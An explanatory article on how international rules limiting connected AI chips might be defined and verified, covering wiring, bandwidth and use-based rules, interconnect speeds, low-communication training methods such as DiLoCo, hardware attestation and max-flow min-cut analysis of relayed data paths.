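# Should a rule on AI chips govern the wiring between them or how fast they can exchange data?

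## What could a rule about connected AI chips measure?

AI chips, also called AI accelerators, are processors for the arithmetic of training and running AI models. Developers train the largest models on many thousands of these chips at once, and the chips must keep exchanging data as they work. The data travels over the interconnect, which consists of cables, circuit-board traces, switches and network cards. Governments have written export rules about the interconnect, and researchers have proposed treaties under which countries would limit how many chips anyone may connect or how fast connected chips may exchange data. Any such rule must define "connected", which is hard to do with current hardware.

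The GB200 NVL72, for example, is a rack of 72 AI chips from NVIDIA, the dominant designer of such chips, which it calls graphics processing units (GPUs). Each chip has 18 fast links. NVIDIA's *Network Fabrics*, a design guide for clusters of these racks, shows each link going to a different switch chip, which takes in data on one port and sends it out on another. Because all 18 links go to switches, none connects two AI chips directly, but each AI chip can still send data to any of the other 71 at the full speed of its links.

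Suppose a treaty forbids connecting more than sixteen AI chips, and an inspector finds this rack. The owner points out that no cable joins any two of the chips. The inspector replies that all 72 exchange data as fast as the hardware allows. Both are right about the facts, but they disagree about whether the treaty measures connection by cables or by speed.

Speed matters to the inspector because chips exchange data repeatedly during training, which adjusts a model's numerical parameters in many small steps. In one common arrangement, several groups of chips each hold a copy of the model and calculate adjustments from their own share of the data. The groups then average their adjustments before taking the next step, and chips do no useful work while they wait for the average. O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development*, give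 more than 100,000 H100s (an NVIDIA chip of 2022) as an example of the scale at which leading developers work, and they treat fast connections among the chips as essential under current training techniques. If they are right, limiting connections between chips would also limit training.

A tight cap on data could also be fairly selective, ruling out large training runs while letting the same chips keep serving customers. Scher and Thiergart (2024) point out in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* that chips that only answer users' questions have to pass text in and out, and text is tiny next to a full set of adjustments to a large model.

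### How fast the links are

Bandwidth is the amount of data a connection can carry per second. Latency is the delay before the first piece of a message arrives, however large the message is. Delivering a message takes roughly

time = latency + (message size ÷ bandwidth)

so latency matters most for short messages and bandwidth for long ones. The adjustments to a large model make a very long message, which is probably why most proposals put their limits on bandwidth. Manufacturers tend to quote it in gigabytes per second (GB/s) inside a rack and in gigabits per second (Gbit/s) on a network; 1 GB/s is 8 Gbit/s.

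The fastest links are inside a server or rack. NVIDIA lists 3,600 GB/s per chip for Rubin, its current generation, available between any two of the 72 chips in a rack. Data that leaves the rack goes over a slower network of cards, cables and switches. NVIDIA's *Network Logical Architecture* lists that network's speed as 800 Gbit/s (100 GB/s) per chip for the previous generation's GB300 racks. The links inside those racks carry 900 GB/s in each direction, nine times as much.

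Data can travel between sites over an operator's own optical fibre or over the public internet, which is thousands of times slower. An operator with its own fibre can follow a standard that the Optical Internetworking Forum, an industry body, issued in September 2026. The standard is for sending 1.6 terabits per second on a single wavelength of light over distances up to 120 km, according to Semiconductor Today's *OIF releases critical 1600ZR Coherent Interface IA* (2026). In *Covenant-72B*, Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues (2026) trained a language model across many sites over ordinary internet connections, and measured its performance with each site limited to 500 megabits per second for downloads and 110 for uploads.

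The table converts these figures to one direction and shows how long a 90 GB message would take, ignoring latency and assuming nothing else is using the link.

| Link | Bandwidth, one way | Time for 90 GB |
|---|---|---|
| Inside a Rubin rack, per chip | 1,800 GB/s | 0.05 seconds |
| Between GB300 racks, per chip | 100 GB/s | 0.9 seconds |
| Private fibre between sites, per wavelength | 200 GB/s | 0.45 seconds |
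| Public internet, one site's upload | about 0.014 GB/s | about 1 hour 49 minutes |

A rule that limits bandwidth must specify how to count it. NVIDIA's headline figures for links inside a rack add the two directions together, so a GB300 chip's 1,800 GB/s is 900 GB/s each way. A threshold of 1,000 GB/s would cover the chip only if the rule counted both directions. The rule must also specify whether the limit applies to each chip or to a connection that many chips share. One wavelength on a private fibre carries twice as much as a GB300 chip's network connection, but a whole site shares it. NVIDIA's basic design for a cluster of GB200 racks holds 576 chips, and NVIDIA recommends connecting it to the customer's wider network with at least two links of 100 Gbit/s. Two links would give each chip about a third of a gigabit per second.

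Data can also leave a modern chip by more than one route. The GB300 design has a separate network for storage and users, with two 400 Gbit/s ports on each tray of four chips, and a third network for managing the machines, at 1 Gbit/s per port. Unplugging the training network leaves the others in place. O'Gara and colleagues describe an evasion of this sort, in which data goes from an AI chip to the server's ordinary processor and then to other AI chips, probably with some loss of performance. Any device that passes data between two chips is a relay, such as the ordinary processor here or the switches in the opening example. A third AI chip could also serve as a relay.

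### Wiring, capability and use

A rule about connected chips can be based on the physical connection between them, how fast the hardware lets them exchange data, or what they actually do together.

Compliance with a **wiring rule** depends on whether a given physical connection, or kind of connection, exists. An example is "No cable may join an AI chip in one pod to an AI chip in another." A pod is a small group of chips with fast connections inside the group and slow ones to everything outside it.

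A **capability rule** is based on how fast chips could exchange data by any route: "No pod may be able to send or receive more than 1 megabit per second, counting all routes together." Scher and Thiergart calculate this number as an illustration for pods of 128 H100s.

A **use rule** measures what the chips actually send each other or compute together. The United States had one in Executive Order 14110 of 2023, which required developers to report any AI system trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations.

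Under the capability rule, the rack of 72 chips is plainly one connected group. Under the use rule, the answer can change from day to day, since the rack may serve customers on Monday and train a model on Tuesday. The wiring rule, as worded above, does not cover the rack, because the cables run to switches.

A drafter can fix that wording by adding switches. The next owner will then route data through a server's processor, so the drafter has to add processors too, then storage machines and anything else that can relay data. Eventually the list becomes "no path of any kind", which almost no two computers with internet access could satisfy. A wiring rule therefore has to name the kinds of connection it covers, and in choosing them the drafter is implicitly guessing which are fast enough to matter.

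Published proposals often mix the three. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) describes preventing large clusters by either capping the bandwidth between chips or fixing the number of chips that can communicate during a training run. The bandwidth cap is a capability rule, but the fixed number is harder to classify because "can communicate" doesn't specify a speed and "during a training run" refers to how the chips are used.

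O'Gara and colleagues offer a similar choice. Under one of their mechanisms, a regulator could set an adjustable cap on either the number of interconnected chips or the total bandwidth between them. A hundred chips on a very slow network would count as a hundred toward a cap on numbers but use almost none of a cap on bandwidth. Their other mechanism, the fixed set, is a predefined pod of chips with fast links inside and severely restricted communication outside. It combines a rule about membership with a rule about speed, so an inspector would have to check both.

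### Forbidding a connection and demonstrating one

Some rules forbid a connection, and others require the chip owner to declare or demonstrate one. The owner, who makes the claim, is called the prover, and the outside party who checks it is called the verifier.

A dishonest owner hides connections when a rule bans them, but is tempted to fake them when a rule requires owners to demonstrate them. For example, if an agreement requires every chip in a data centre to stay plugged into a monitored switch, an owner who has secretly moved forty chips to another building will want them to look as if they were still plugged in.

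Part of the technology for checking that second kind of claim already exists. It uses attestation, in which a device cryptographically signs a report about its own identity or configuration. In the version O'Gara and colleagues describe, the device holds a private key and shares the matching public key in advance. It measures some part of its own state, such as which low-level software it has loaded, and signs the result with the private key. The verifier uses the public key to confirm that the report came from that device and that nobody has altered it.

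NVIDIA's *Hopper Multi-GPU (PPCIE) Attestation Example* applies this to the wiring in servers where switches connect several H100s. According to *Architecture*, NVIDIA's companion page on the checking tool, the tool gathers evidence for each chip and switch, compares the results with a policy file, and then checks that the devices are connected in the expected configuration. This is security software for commercial data centres, where the owner usually wants the check to succeed. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) describes a substantial but narrowing gap between commercial attestation and a version that could withstand a hostile state with physical access to the chips.

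The RFC Editor's *RFC 9334*, a general specification of attestation for the internet, uses "attester" for the party that produces evidence about itself. In a data centre, the attester is the device. It can be confused with the prover, which is the owner, who decides which devices the verifier can query. Every chip on the owner's list may report accurately while the owner leaves other chips off the list.

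A duty to declare connections can give owners a reason to understate them or to exaggerate them. If the law demands a report on every cluster above a certain size, and a report brings scrutiny, owners have the same reason to leave connections out as they would under a ban. O'Gara and colleagues worry that developers will report only some of their training and conceal the rest. If declaring brings a benefit, such as a licence or credit for chips that are accounted for, owners again have a reason to exaggerate. A drafter has to ask what the owner gains from each false answer before deciding what evidence to demand.

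### The case for wiring and the case for capability

A use rule comes closest to what regulators worry about, but checking compliance usually means learning something about the work on the chips, which owners guard closely. Owners can also disguise the work. O'Gara and colleagues mention adding irrelevant computation or splitting a job among several data centres. Much of the debate is therefore about the other two kinds of rule.

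Wiring is attractive to regulate because people can see it. An inspector can follow a cable, photograph a switch and leave a camera running, and an owner can know before plugging anything in whether it is legal. Scher and Thiergart's proposal relies on this visibility. They would place special networking equipment between pods, with a physical switch that allows either very low bandwidth (around 1 megabit per second) or the normal high rate (around 400 gigabits per second). Inspectors would check the switch's setting without needing access to the owner's code, data or trained models. That may make inspections acceptable to rival states that would otherwise refuse them.

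Their scheme is meant to limit speed and uses the visible equipment as evidence of it, but checking that equipment is not enough. A cable that looks slow may be fast, so they also want to monitor the supply chain for approved cables. A hidden radio could carry data without a cable, so they suggest enclosing each pod in a metal cage that blocks radio signals.

The capability argument for limiting speed is that joint training depends on data arriving in time, whatever route it takes. A ban on particular cables still allows a fast path through a relay, and a broader ban can catch a slow management cable that is of little use for training. A speed limit would restrict the fast relay and allow the slow cable, and it need not change when a manufacturer rearranges the inside of a rack.

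A bandwidth limit needs a number, and the number can go out of date. Lidin and colleagues trained their 72-billion-parameter model across up to twenty sites at a time, most with eight chips each. On the internet connections in the table, the chips still spent about 94.5% of their time computing. *Agora* (2026), from the company Pluralis Research, reports a 40-day run on 330 contributors' machines, mostly with consumer chips and home-grade connections. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* cites earlier research of this kind, from DeepMind, as undermining the whole premise that a bandwidth limit would much delay the training of leading models. That seems to overstate the evidence. Twenty sites with eight chips each have 160 chips in total, while a leading developer's cluster has 100,000 or more, and *Agora* itself describes training at the multi-billion to trillion-parameter scale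 as still confined to data centres with fast interconnects. But a regulator who had set the limit at household internet speed, believing that nobody could train a large model over such a connection, would already have to lower it.

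## How fast must chips exchange data to train together?

Chips can usefully train together if they don't spend too much of their time waiting for each other's data. Engineers express this as utilisation:

utilisation = computing time ÷ (computing time + waiting time)

At 95% utilisation, a training run takes about 5% longer than it would if data arrived instantly, and at 50% it takes twice as long. A company that rents its chips by the hour wants close to 95%, but an owner who is evading a treaty might accept 50%. The link speed needed for either depends on how the developer divides the work among the chips, because that determines what they send each other.

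### Four ways to divide the work

A language model is a stack of layers. It takes in text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Each layer turns each token's list of numbers into a new list for the next layer. Training runs this computation forwards to make a prediction, then backwards to calculate the gradients, which indicate how to change each parameter to improve the prediction.

Lidin and colleagues trained a 72-billion-parameter model over the internet. It has 80 layers, and each passes on 8,192 numbers per token. A site processed about 393,000 tokens in each step, so at two bytes per number, one layer's output came to 6.4 GB.

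In tensor parallelism, several chips share the arithmetic of every layer and must combine their partial results before the next layer can start. They usually do this twice per layer going forwards and twice going backwards. For this model, that would mean 320 exchanges in each pass and about 2 TB of data per step. The chips stop at every exchange, so latency matters as well as bandwidth. Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI's power problem?* puts the delay over 4,800 km of optical fibre at 24 milliseconds, and 320 such delays would add nearly eight seconds to each pass. Developers therefore keep tensor parallelism inside a server or rack.

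Pipeline parallelism gives each chip, or group of chips, a few whole layers. Data crosses only at the boundary between one group's layers and the next, which in this model would mean 6.4 GB forwards and the same amount backwards. A chip can start on the next portion of text while earlier results are travelling, so bandwidth matters more than latency. The method also suits large models. Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) explains that doubling the width of the layers doubles the data that crosses but quadruples the computation, which leaves more time for sending. Pluralis Research has compressed this traffic by up to 100 times and trained an 8-billion-parameter model this way.

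In some models, certain layers contain many sub-networks, called experts, and each token passes through only a few of them. Expert parallelism places different experts on different chips. At each of these layers, every chip sends the numbers representing its tokens to the chips that hold the experts those tokens need, then waits for the results. These exchanges are frequent and can run between any of the chips, so they need both high bandwidth and low latency.

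In data parallelism, groups of chips that each hold a full copy of the model average their gradients once per step. For the 72-billion-parameter model, the gradients total 144 GB, so the speed of the exchange depends almost entirely on bandwidth.

Large training runs combine these methods. *De-risking Interconnect Limits for AI Verification* (Sarbakysh and Moskvin, 2026) describes tensor, pipeline and expert parallelism as running among dozens of chips, or perhaps a few hundred. Data parallelism then joins those groups into one run, so a limit on data between pods mainly affects data parallelism.

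### What one exchange costs

Sarbakysh and Moskvin use DeepSeek-R1 as an example. This Chinese model has 671 billion parameters, and its developer used H800s, a version of the H100 with slower links. At two bytes each, the model's gradients total 1.34 TB. Sending them once takes about 27 seconds at 400 Gbit/s and about 30 hours at 100 Mbit/s.

A step might take ten seconds of computing, so even the 400 Gbit/s link would leave the chips idle most of the time. Data centres avoid this by using many links at once. In a GB200 rack, each of the 72 chips has its own 400 Gbit/s connection and can send its own part of the gradients, which cuts the exchange time to 0.37 seconds.

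Averaging the gradients takes somewhat more traffic than sending them once. In a common method, the groups form a ring and pass partial sums around it. Each of *n* groups sends 2(*n* − 1)/*n* times the size of the gradients, which is 1 times for two groups and 1.75 times for eight.

A developer could exchange gradients fewer times by processing more text in each step, but beyond a point called the critical batch size, extra text improves the gradients less and less. Epoch AI estimates that DeepSeek's base model needed about 235,000 steps. Training it with ordinary data parallelism over a typical home connection, with an upload speed of 60 Mbit/s, would have taken about 5,000 years.

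Sarbakysh and Moskvin consider a 72-chip server that only answers users' questions. They assume that each chip handles around 10,000 tokens per second, at two bytes per token, so the server exchanges about 1.4 MB/s with the outside world. Sending training gradients once every ten seconds takes 134 GB/s, nearly 100,000 times as much. On these figures, a regulator could set a limit almost anywhere between these two rates and stop training without disrupting service to users.

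An owner with enough money can buy the bandwidth to train a model across distant sites. Epoch AI designed a hypothetical network of 23 sites in the eastern United States to train a model with 72 trillion parameters, about a hundred times the size of DeepSeek's. Neighbouring sites would need a 6 million Gbit/s connection to exchange gradients in about 220 milliseconds of a five-second step. Epoch AI estimated that the network would cost $410 million, less than 1% of the cost of building the data centres. An inspector therefore can't conclude from distance alone that two sites can't train together by the ordinary method.

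### Exchanging less often

Low-communication training removes most of the exchanges. The best-known version is DiLoCo (short for Distributed Low-Communication), which researchers at Google DeepMind published in November 2023. Charles, Teston and colleagues (2025), in *Communication-Efficient Language Model Training Scales Reliably and Robustly*, set out how it works:

1. Every group of chips starts with the same copy of the model.
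2. Each group trains its copy on its own data for a fixed number of local steps, without contacting the others.
3. Each group subtracts its new parameters from the ones it started with. The difference is called a pseudo-gradient, because the next stage treats it like a gradient.
4. The groups average their pseudo-gradients.
5. They use the average to update the starting parameters, usually with some momentum carried over from earlier rounds. Every group takes the result as its new copy and returns to stage 2.

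A pseudo-gradient has as many numbers as an ordinary gradient, but if the groups take 100 local steps between exchanges, they send it a hundredth as often. They can also compress it. In Lidin and colleagues' run, each site divided its pseudo-gradient into blocks of 4,096 numbers and sent only the 64 largest in each, using 2 bits for each value and 12 for its position. This cut each block from 131,072 bits (4,096 numbers at 32 bits each) to 896, a 146-fold reduction. The site then carried 95% of what it hadn't sent into its next pseudo-gradient, so that small but persistent changes were eventually sent.

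The average rate at which a group must send data is

average rate = data size ÷ (local steps × step time × compression factor)

The table applies this to the 671-billion-parameter model, with ten-second steps. The data size already assumes two bytes per number instead of four, so the table counts Lidin and colleagues' compression as 73-fold.

| Method | Local steps | Compression | Average rate |
|---|---|---|---|
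| Ordinary data parallelism | 1 | none | 134,000 MB/s |
| DiLoCo | 100 | none | 1,340 MB/s |
| DiLoCo with 4-bit numbers | 100 | 4× | 336 MB/s |
| Lidin and colleagues' settings | 30 | 73× | 61 MB/s |
| The same with more local steps | 500 | 73× | 3.7 MB/s |

The rate in the last row is less than three times the 1.4 MB/s of the server that only answers questions. But it is speculative because it combines settings from separate experiments on smaller models, and a model of this size might learn badly with both settings at once.

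Some training methods also reduce the amount of data chips must exchange. LoRA, a method for adapting an existing model, trains only a small fraction of the parameters, so chips send fewer gradients. In *Decentralised AI Training and Inference with BlockTrain*, Toth and Oprisa (2026) train separate blocks of a model on their own objectives, so no machine has to send updates for the whole model. They have tried this only at very small scale.

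A link that only matches the average data rate is enough only if the groups of chips can send data while they compute. In the original DiLoCo, they stop computing during each exchange, so a run at 95% utilisation has only 5% of its time for exchanges and needs a link about twenty times faster than the average rate. A later version, Streaming DiLoCo, divides the model into parts and exchanges them at different times while computing continues. This spreads the data over more time, so the run would stay under a limit on peak speed that the original version would exceed.

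### Results so far

Training with fewer exchanges can produce a slightly worse model. Charles and colleagues measured this by loss, which is lower when a model predicts unseen text better. With 30 local steps and eight groups, the loss was 3.9% higher than under ordinary data parallelism for a model of 35 million parameters, but only 1.1% higher at 2.4 billion. At 10 billion, it was 0.19% lower than under ordinary data parallelism with two groups and 0.29% higher with four. The penalty shrinks as models grow and rises with the number of groups.

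Making up for a small difference in loss can take a lot of extra computation. Epoch AI interprets the same results as showing that going from one group to eight is like training with 1.5 times less computation. Extrapolating, it suggests that 10,000 groups would need about six times as much computation as a single data centre. That goes far beyond the data, but the extra computation would matter to anyone hoping to replace a data centre with thousands of hidden servers. Eight large hidden sites would need much less of it.

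*Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (Douillard, Rush and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to train without groups having to keep pace with each other. Each group sends parts of its model to a central program, which averages whatever has arrived, so a slow or broken group doesn't hold up the rest. A 9-billion-parameter model trained this way with eight groups averaged 68.0 on text benchmarks and 55.3 on tests with images, compared with 67.8 and 56.2 for ordinary data parallelism. The team also found that simple compression of pseudo-gradients to 4-bit numbers raised a smaller model's loss by 0.09%, but compression to 2-bit numbers raised it by 32%. Lidin and colleagues used 2-bit numbers successfully, probably because their sites kept track of what they hadn't sent.

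The same team trained a 12-billion-parameter model with eight groups of chips spread across the United States. *Decoupled DiLoCo* (Douillard, 2026), a shorter account of the work, gives the bandwidth between regions as 2 to 5 Gbit/s. The table compares that run with Lidin and colleagues' run and the main simulations. The last column shows the bandwidth that ordinary data parallelism would need for the same utilisation, where the researchers calculated it.

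| Experiment | Parameters | Bandwidth | Utilisation | Ordinary method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Charles and colleagues, simulated, 100 local steps | 671 billion | 72 Gbit/s | 95% | 687 Gbit/s |
| The same | 671 billion | 4.3 Gbit/s | 50% | 324 Gbit/s |
| Douillard, Rush and colleagues, simulated, eight sites, 4-bit numbers | 5 billion | 0.84 Gbit/s | 95% | 198 Gbit/s |
| Douillard, Rush and colleagues, real run | 12 billion | 2–5 Gbit/s | About as fast as in one data centre | – |
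| Lidin and colleagues, real run | 72 billion | 0.11 Gbit/s up, 0.5 down | 94.5% | – |

In the simulation of the 671-billion-parameter model, an owner who accepts 50% utilisation instead of 95% needs only about a seventeenth of the bandwidth. A regulator who bases a bandwidth threshold on what commercial developers find efficient would therefore set it much too high to stop someone willing to train more slowly.

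In the 12-billion-parameter run, ordinary data parallelism over the same connections was more than ten times slower. Douillard, Rush and colleagues call this comparison "somewhat contrived", because a large project would have arranged more bandwidth in advance.

Lidin and colleagues trained the largest model of the real runs over the slowest links. Their compression settings imply that each site sent about 2 GB per round and downloaded up to nineteen other sites' updates, or 37 GB. That download would take about ten minutes at 500 Mbit/s, yet they report an average of only 70 seconds of communication after each 20 minutes of computing. These figures are hard to reconcile unless much of the downloading happened during the computing, or the real connections were faster than the stated limits. Spread over the whole round, the traffic averages about 12 Mbit/s up and 235 Mbit/s down, which would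 fit within those limits.

Each site's downloads in this design also grow with the number of sites, so with 200 sites, each would need to download about ten times as much data as with 20. Each site uploaded its updates to commercial cloud storage, and the others downloaded them from there. Because the sites had no direct connections to each other, a rule on wiring between sites would have had no links to regulate.

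### How far this is from the frontier

By a standard estimate, training takes six operations per parameter per token. Lidin and colleagues trained on about 1.1 trillion tokens, so they used roughly 5 × 10<sup>23</sup> operations. That is about 1/200 of the reporting threshold in Executive Order 14110 and about a thousandth of Epoch AI's estimate for Grok 4, a leading model of 2025. Their model is comparable to LLaMA-2-70B, which Meta released in 2023. On MMLU, a test of knowledge in many subjects, their model scored 67.1% and Meta's scored 65.6%. On HellaSwag, a test of common sense, theirs scored 80.6% and Meta's scored 84.3%. Meta used nearly twice as much text, but the data differed, so the comparison is loose.

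Epoch AI concluded in December 2025 that internet bandwidth was probably sufficient for training at frontier scale, but it expected a shortage of chips to be the obstacle. The largest active network it found had about 1/300 of the throughput of a frontier data centre. The computation used in training runs over the internet had grown about 20-fold a year since 2020, against fivefold for frontier training. If both trends held, internet runs would match frontier runs in about five and a half years. Epoch AI doubted that this would happen, because volunteers and small companies would struggle to gather enough chips.

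This is less reassuring for those writing a treaty than for a regulator worried about volunteers. *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (2025) distinguishes communities that train models over the internet from large companies that spread a run over several of their own clusters. A company or government of that size already has the chips and can buy better connections than a household's. But it lacks public evidence that low-communication methods work on the largest models, since the real runs above trained models of at most 72 billion parameters.

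### Reinforcement learning

Everything so far concerns pre-training, in which a model learns to predict text. Developers then use reinforcement learning, in which the model makes many attempts at a problem, a program scores them, and the developer adjusts the parameters to make the better attempts more likely. Most of the computing work is generating the attempts. This is inference, the same process the model uses to answer users' questions.

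The machines that generate attempts only need to send text and receive updated parameters, not exchange gradients. An attempt of 10,000 tokens is about 20 kilobytes, while a new copy of a 32-billion-parameter model is 64 GB and takes about 85 minutes to download at 100 Mbit/s. The machines can keep working during the download, using a version of the model that is a few steps out of date. Only the machines that update the model need fast links to each other, and those can be in a single pod.

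Prime Intellect, a company that organises training over the internet, did this with a 32-billion-parameter model in a run called INTELLECT-2. According to Epoch AI, more than 800 machines took part, and generating attempts used four times as much computing power as updating the model.

A tight limit on outgoing data would barely affect such a run. A limit on incoming data could slow it, but honest operators also have to download a model before they can serve it, and Sarbakysh and Moskvin found that this loading exceeded their proposed limit. If the rule exempts model loading, an owner could use the exemption to deliver each new version of the model during reinforcement learning. Sarbakysh and Moskvin didn't test reinforcement learning, and they list it among the cases their limit may not cover.

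### What happens to a fixed threshold

Executive Order 14110 applied its reporting requirement for large clusters to those with networking above a fixed speed of 100 Gbit/s, according to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*. The order dates from October 2023, a month before the first DiLoCo paper, and President Trump revoked it in January 2025. By 2025, Charles and colleagues had simulated a model of DeepSeek's size training across sites at 95% utilisation over 72 Gbit/s.

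In the same simulation, ordinary data parallelism needs several hundred Gbit/s, so 100 was a cautious choice for the methods of the time. But a speed threshold separates training from other work only for a given model size, step time, number of local steps and degree of compression, and the owner chooses all of these.

Larger models and faster chips raise the required speed. Larger models have more gradients to send, and faster chips finish their local steps sooner, so they have to exchange data more often. Better training methods have so far more than offset this. For the 671-billion-parameter model, Lidin and colleagues' settings would cut the average data rate about 2,200-fold compared with ordinary data parallelism, if they work at that size.

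A regulator can respond by lowering the threshold, and Sarbakysh and Moskvin's limit of 1 MB/s was low enough to expose a basic DiLoCo run in a small test. But the threshold can't go below what customers' traffic requires. Chips training with ordinary data parallelism must exchange nearly 100,000 times as much data as a text server. With Lidin and colleagues' settings, they must exchange about 43 times as much, and with 500 local steps, less than three times as much. A law that sets a speed limit therefore needs a procedure for revising it, and eventually there may be no limit that stops training while still letting the chips serve customers.

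## When is an indirect path as good as a direct cable?

A speed limit has to count every route between two chips, including routes through switches, processors and other chips. A large data centre has too many routes to add up one at a time, and they share cables. An inspector doesn't need to add them up, because the rate between two chips depends only on the narrowest point that all their routes have to cross.

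### The tightest cut

In a diagram of the network, each chip or switch is a point and each connection is an arrow. The arrow from point u to point v has a capacity c(u, v), the most data it can carry per second. Suppose chip A is sending data to chip B, and each relay passes data on at the rate it receives it.

Now draw a boundary around some group of points, S, that includes A but not B. The lines that lead out across the boundary form a cut, with total capacity

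C(S) = sum of c(u, v) for every line from a point u inside S to a point v outside S

All the data going from A to B must cross the boundary, so the rate can't exceed C(S). That holds for every boundary between A and B, so the cut with the smallest total sets the ceiling. The max-flow min-cut theorem, which Lester Ford and Delbert Fulkerson published in the 1950s, states that A and B can actually reach this ceiling:

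maximum rate from A to B = smallest C(S) among all groups S that contain A but not B

To see why, suppose A is sending data to B at the highest possible rate, and let S contain A and every point to which A could still send more data. B isn't in S, because the rate to B can't increase. Every line leading out of S must be full, or A could send more data to the point at its far end. No data can be flowing into S from outside either, because A could replace it with its own data and the outside point could send the displaced data elsewhere, which would put that point in S. So the rate from A to B equals C(S).

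For example, suppose A and B share no cable, but each has a 200 GB/s line to each of two relays, R1 and R2. Four possible boundaries separate A from B.

| Inside the boundary | Lines that cross it | Total capacity |
|---|---|---|
| A | A to R1, A to R2 | 400 GB/s |
| A and R1 | R1 to B, A to R2 | 400 GB/s |
| A and R2 | A to R1, R2 to B | 400 GB/s |
| A, R1 and R2 | R1 to B, R2 to B | 400 GB/s |

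The smallest total is 400 GB/s, so the two chips can exchange data as fast as they could over a direct 400 GB/s cable. If the line from R2 to B carried only 100 GB/s, the last two totals and the maximum rate would fall to 300 GB/s.

### Relays in ordinary servers

Most of NVIDIA's large servers work like this example. NVIDIA calls the fast links inside a server or rack NVLink, and the switch chips between them NVSwitch. *NVIDIA Fabric Manager*, a guide the company has updated since 2019, describes eight-chip servers in which every AI chip's NVLink connections end at an NVSwitch. An H100 server has four of these switches. A B200 server has two, and each AI chip has nine links to each switch. An older design joins two boards of eight chips using only switch-to-switch NVLink connections, so data going from one board to the other passes through two switches.

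A drafter could easily miss this, because NVIDIA also calls NVLink a "direct GPU-to-GPU interconnect", which is a fair description of its speed but not of its wiring.

Some smaller servers do have such cables. *Move the Query, Not the Cache* (2026) describes machines with four H100s and no NVSwitch, in which six links join each pair of chips. An H100 has 18 links of 25 GB/s each way, so six carry 150 GB/s each way. The table compares the highest rate at which two H100s can exchange data in each kind of server, assuming the other chips are idle.

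| Server | Direct links between the two chips | Maximum rate, one way |
|---|---|---|
| Four chips, direct links only | 6 | 150 GB/s |
| Four chips, with the other two as relays | 6 | 450 GB/s |
| Eight chips, through switches | 0 | 450 GB/s |

A rule that counted directly wired chips would treat the four-chip server as a group of four and the eight-chip server as eight separate chips. Yet any two chips in the eight-chip server can exchange data three times as fast as the direct links in the four-chip server allow.

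The case in the middle row requires software to relay data. According to *The Landscape of GPU-Centric Communication* (2024), NVLink doesn't find indirect routes by itself, so data between chips that share no link has to go through another chip. *Accelerating Intra-Node GPU-to-GPU Communication Through Multi-Path Transfers with CUDA Graphs* (Sojoodi, Temuçin and colleagues, 2026) describes software that splits a message between the direct links, the two other chips and the server's processor. On older four-chip servers, it reached up to 2.95 times the bandwidth of the direct links alone. The three NVLink routes could give at most three times the direct links' bandwidth, and the processor added little.

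### What happens when a rule forbids one cable

A direct cable crosses every cut that separates its two chips, so unplugging it always lowers their maximum rate by the cable's full capacity. In the four-chip server, removing the six links between one pair would cut that pair's maximum from 450 to 300 GB/s, which is still twice what the direct links carried. Connecting the freed ports at both ends to a switch of the same speed would restore the full 450. A ban on a particular cable therefore makes a lasting difference only if it leaves the chips with less total capacity and the work needed the capacity they lost.

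DeepSeek's training cluster, described in *Insights into DeepSeek-V3* (2025), is a large-scale test of leaving out direct connections between chips. Each server has eight chips, each with its own network card. DeepSeek divided the network into eight planes with no links between them, and connected each of a server's cards to a different plane. To send data to a different plane, a chip must first pass it to another card in its own server, through NVLink or the server's ordinary circuitry.

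The company also rewired the cluster as a single network and trained the same model on 2,048 chips both ways. Training processed 272.80 billion tokens a day on the divided network and 272.52 billion on the single network, a difference within normal measurement error.

NVIDIA's communication software already forwards data through NVLink on the single network, so this doesn't quite compare relays with direct routes. The missing links didn't hurt performance because training would have sent little traffic over them. A rule against joining the planes would have done the owner no harm either.

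NVIDIA's *Networking InfiniBand Cluster Bring-up Procedure* recommends a similar layout for AI data centres. Each of a server's network cards connects to a different switch. Data can first cross the server's internal NVSwitch to reach a card that is only one network switch away from its destination, which avoids a longer route through the network.

### One chip's total input and output

The smallest possible boundary contains a single chip. The lines leading out of it are the chip's outputs, so their total capacity limits how fast the chip can send data over all routes combined, no matter how many relays the network has. Likewise, the total capacity of the chip's inputs limits how fast it can receive data.

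For a B200, *Demystifying NVSHMEM* (2026) gives hardware limits of 900 GB/s each way over NVLink and 50 GB/s over the network between servers. Together, those two routes can carry at most 950 GB/s. An inspector would have to add the limits of any other ports, such as the chip's connection to the server's processor, but could ignore the cabling in the rest of the building. The United States set a limit of 600 GB/s on a total of this kind in its 2022 export controls.

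If a chip's total bandwidth is low, every route to or from it is slow. A chip with high total bandwidth may still lack a fast route to a particular chip, because all its capacity may lead to close neighbours. The total also doesn't determine how many chips can work together, since 100,000 chips with modest bandwidth can still form one network.

The same reasoning applies to the connections that leave a pod. Relaying data among the chips inside doesn't raise the total rate at which the pod can exchange data with the outside. Scher and Thiergart's limit of 1 Mbit/s per pod applies to this total.

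### When relays need less capacity than direct cables

A relay can also copy data, which matters when many chips need the same thing. *ForestColl* (Zhao, Maleki and colleagues, 2024) gives an example with two servers of four chips each. Every chip has a line of capacity 10b to a switch in its own server and one of capacity b to a switch that connects the servers. Each chip starts with an eighth of some data of size M and must end up with all of it.

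Each server has to send out four eighths of M, or M ÷ 2, through four lines with a total capacity of 4b, so the job takes at least (M ÷ 2) ÷ 4b, or M ÷ 8b. If each chip instead sent its piece separately to all four chips in the other server, four times as much data would cross between the servers, and the job would take at least four times as long.

For any network of N chips, Zhao and colleagues give the limit as

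time ≥ (M ÷ N) × largest value of (chips inside S ÷ capacity leading out of S)

where S can be any group of points that leaves out at least one chip. They call the cut that gives the largest value the throughput bottleneck cut. Their software finds a schedule that reaches the limit on any network whose connections are equally fast in both directions. In the two-server example, the bottleneck is the boundary around a server. Looking only at one chip's total input, 11b, would suggest that the job could finish in about 36% less time than it really can.

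DeepSeek uses copying in the same way. Its model sends each token to eight experts, which could be in eight different servers. The company restricts each token to experts in at most four servers and sends one copy to each of those servers, where the chips pass it on through NVLink. This saves network capacity but uses some of the chips' processing power.

### Latency and small messages

The max-flow min-cut theorem describes a steady rate, so it leaves out the time data spends inside a relay, which adds to a message's latency.

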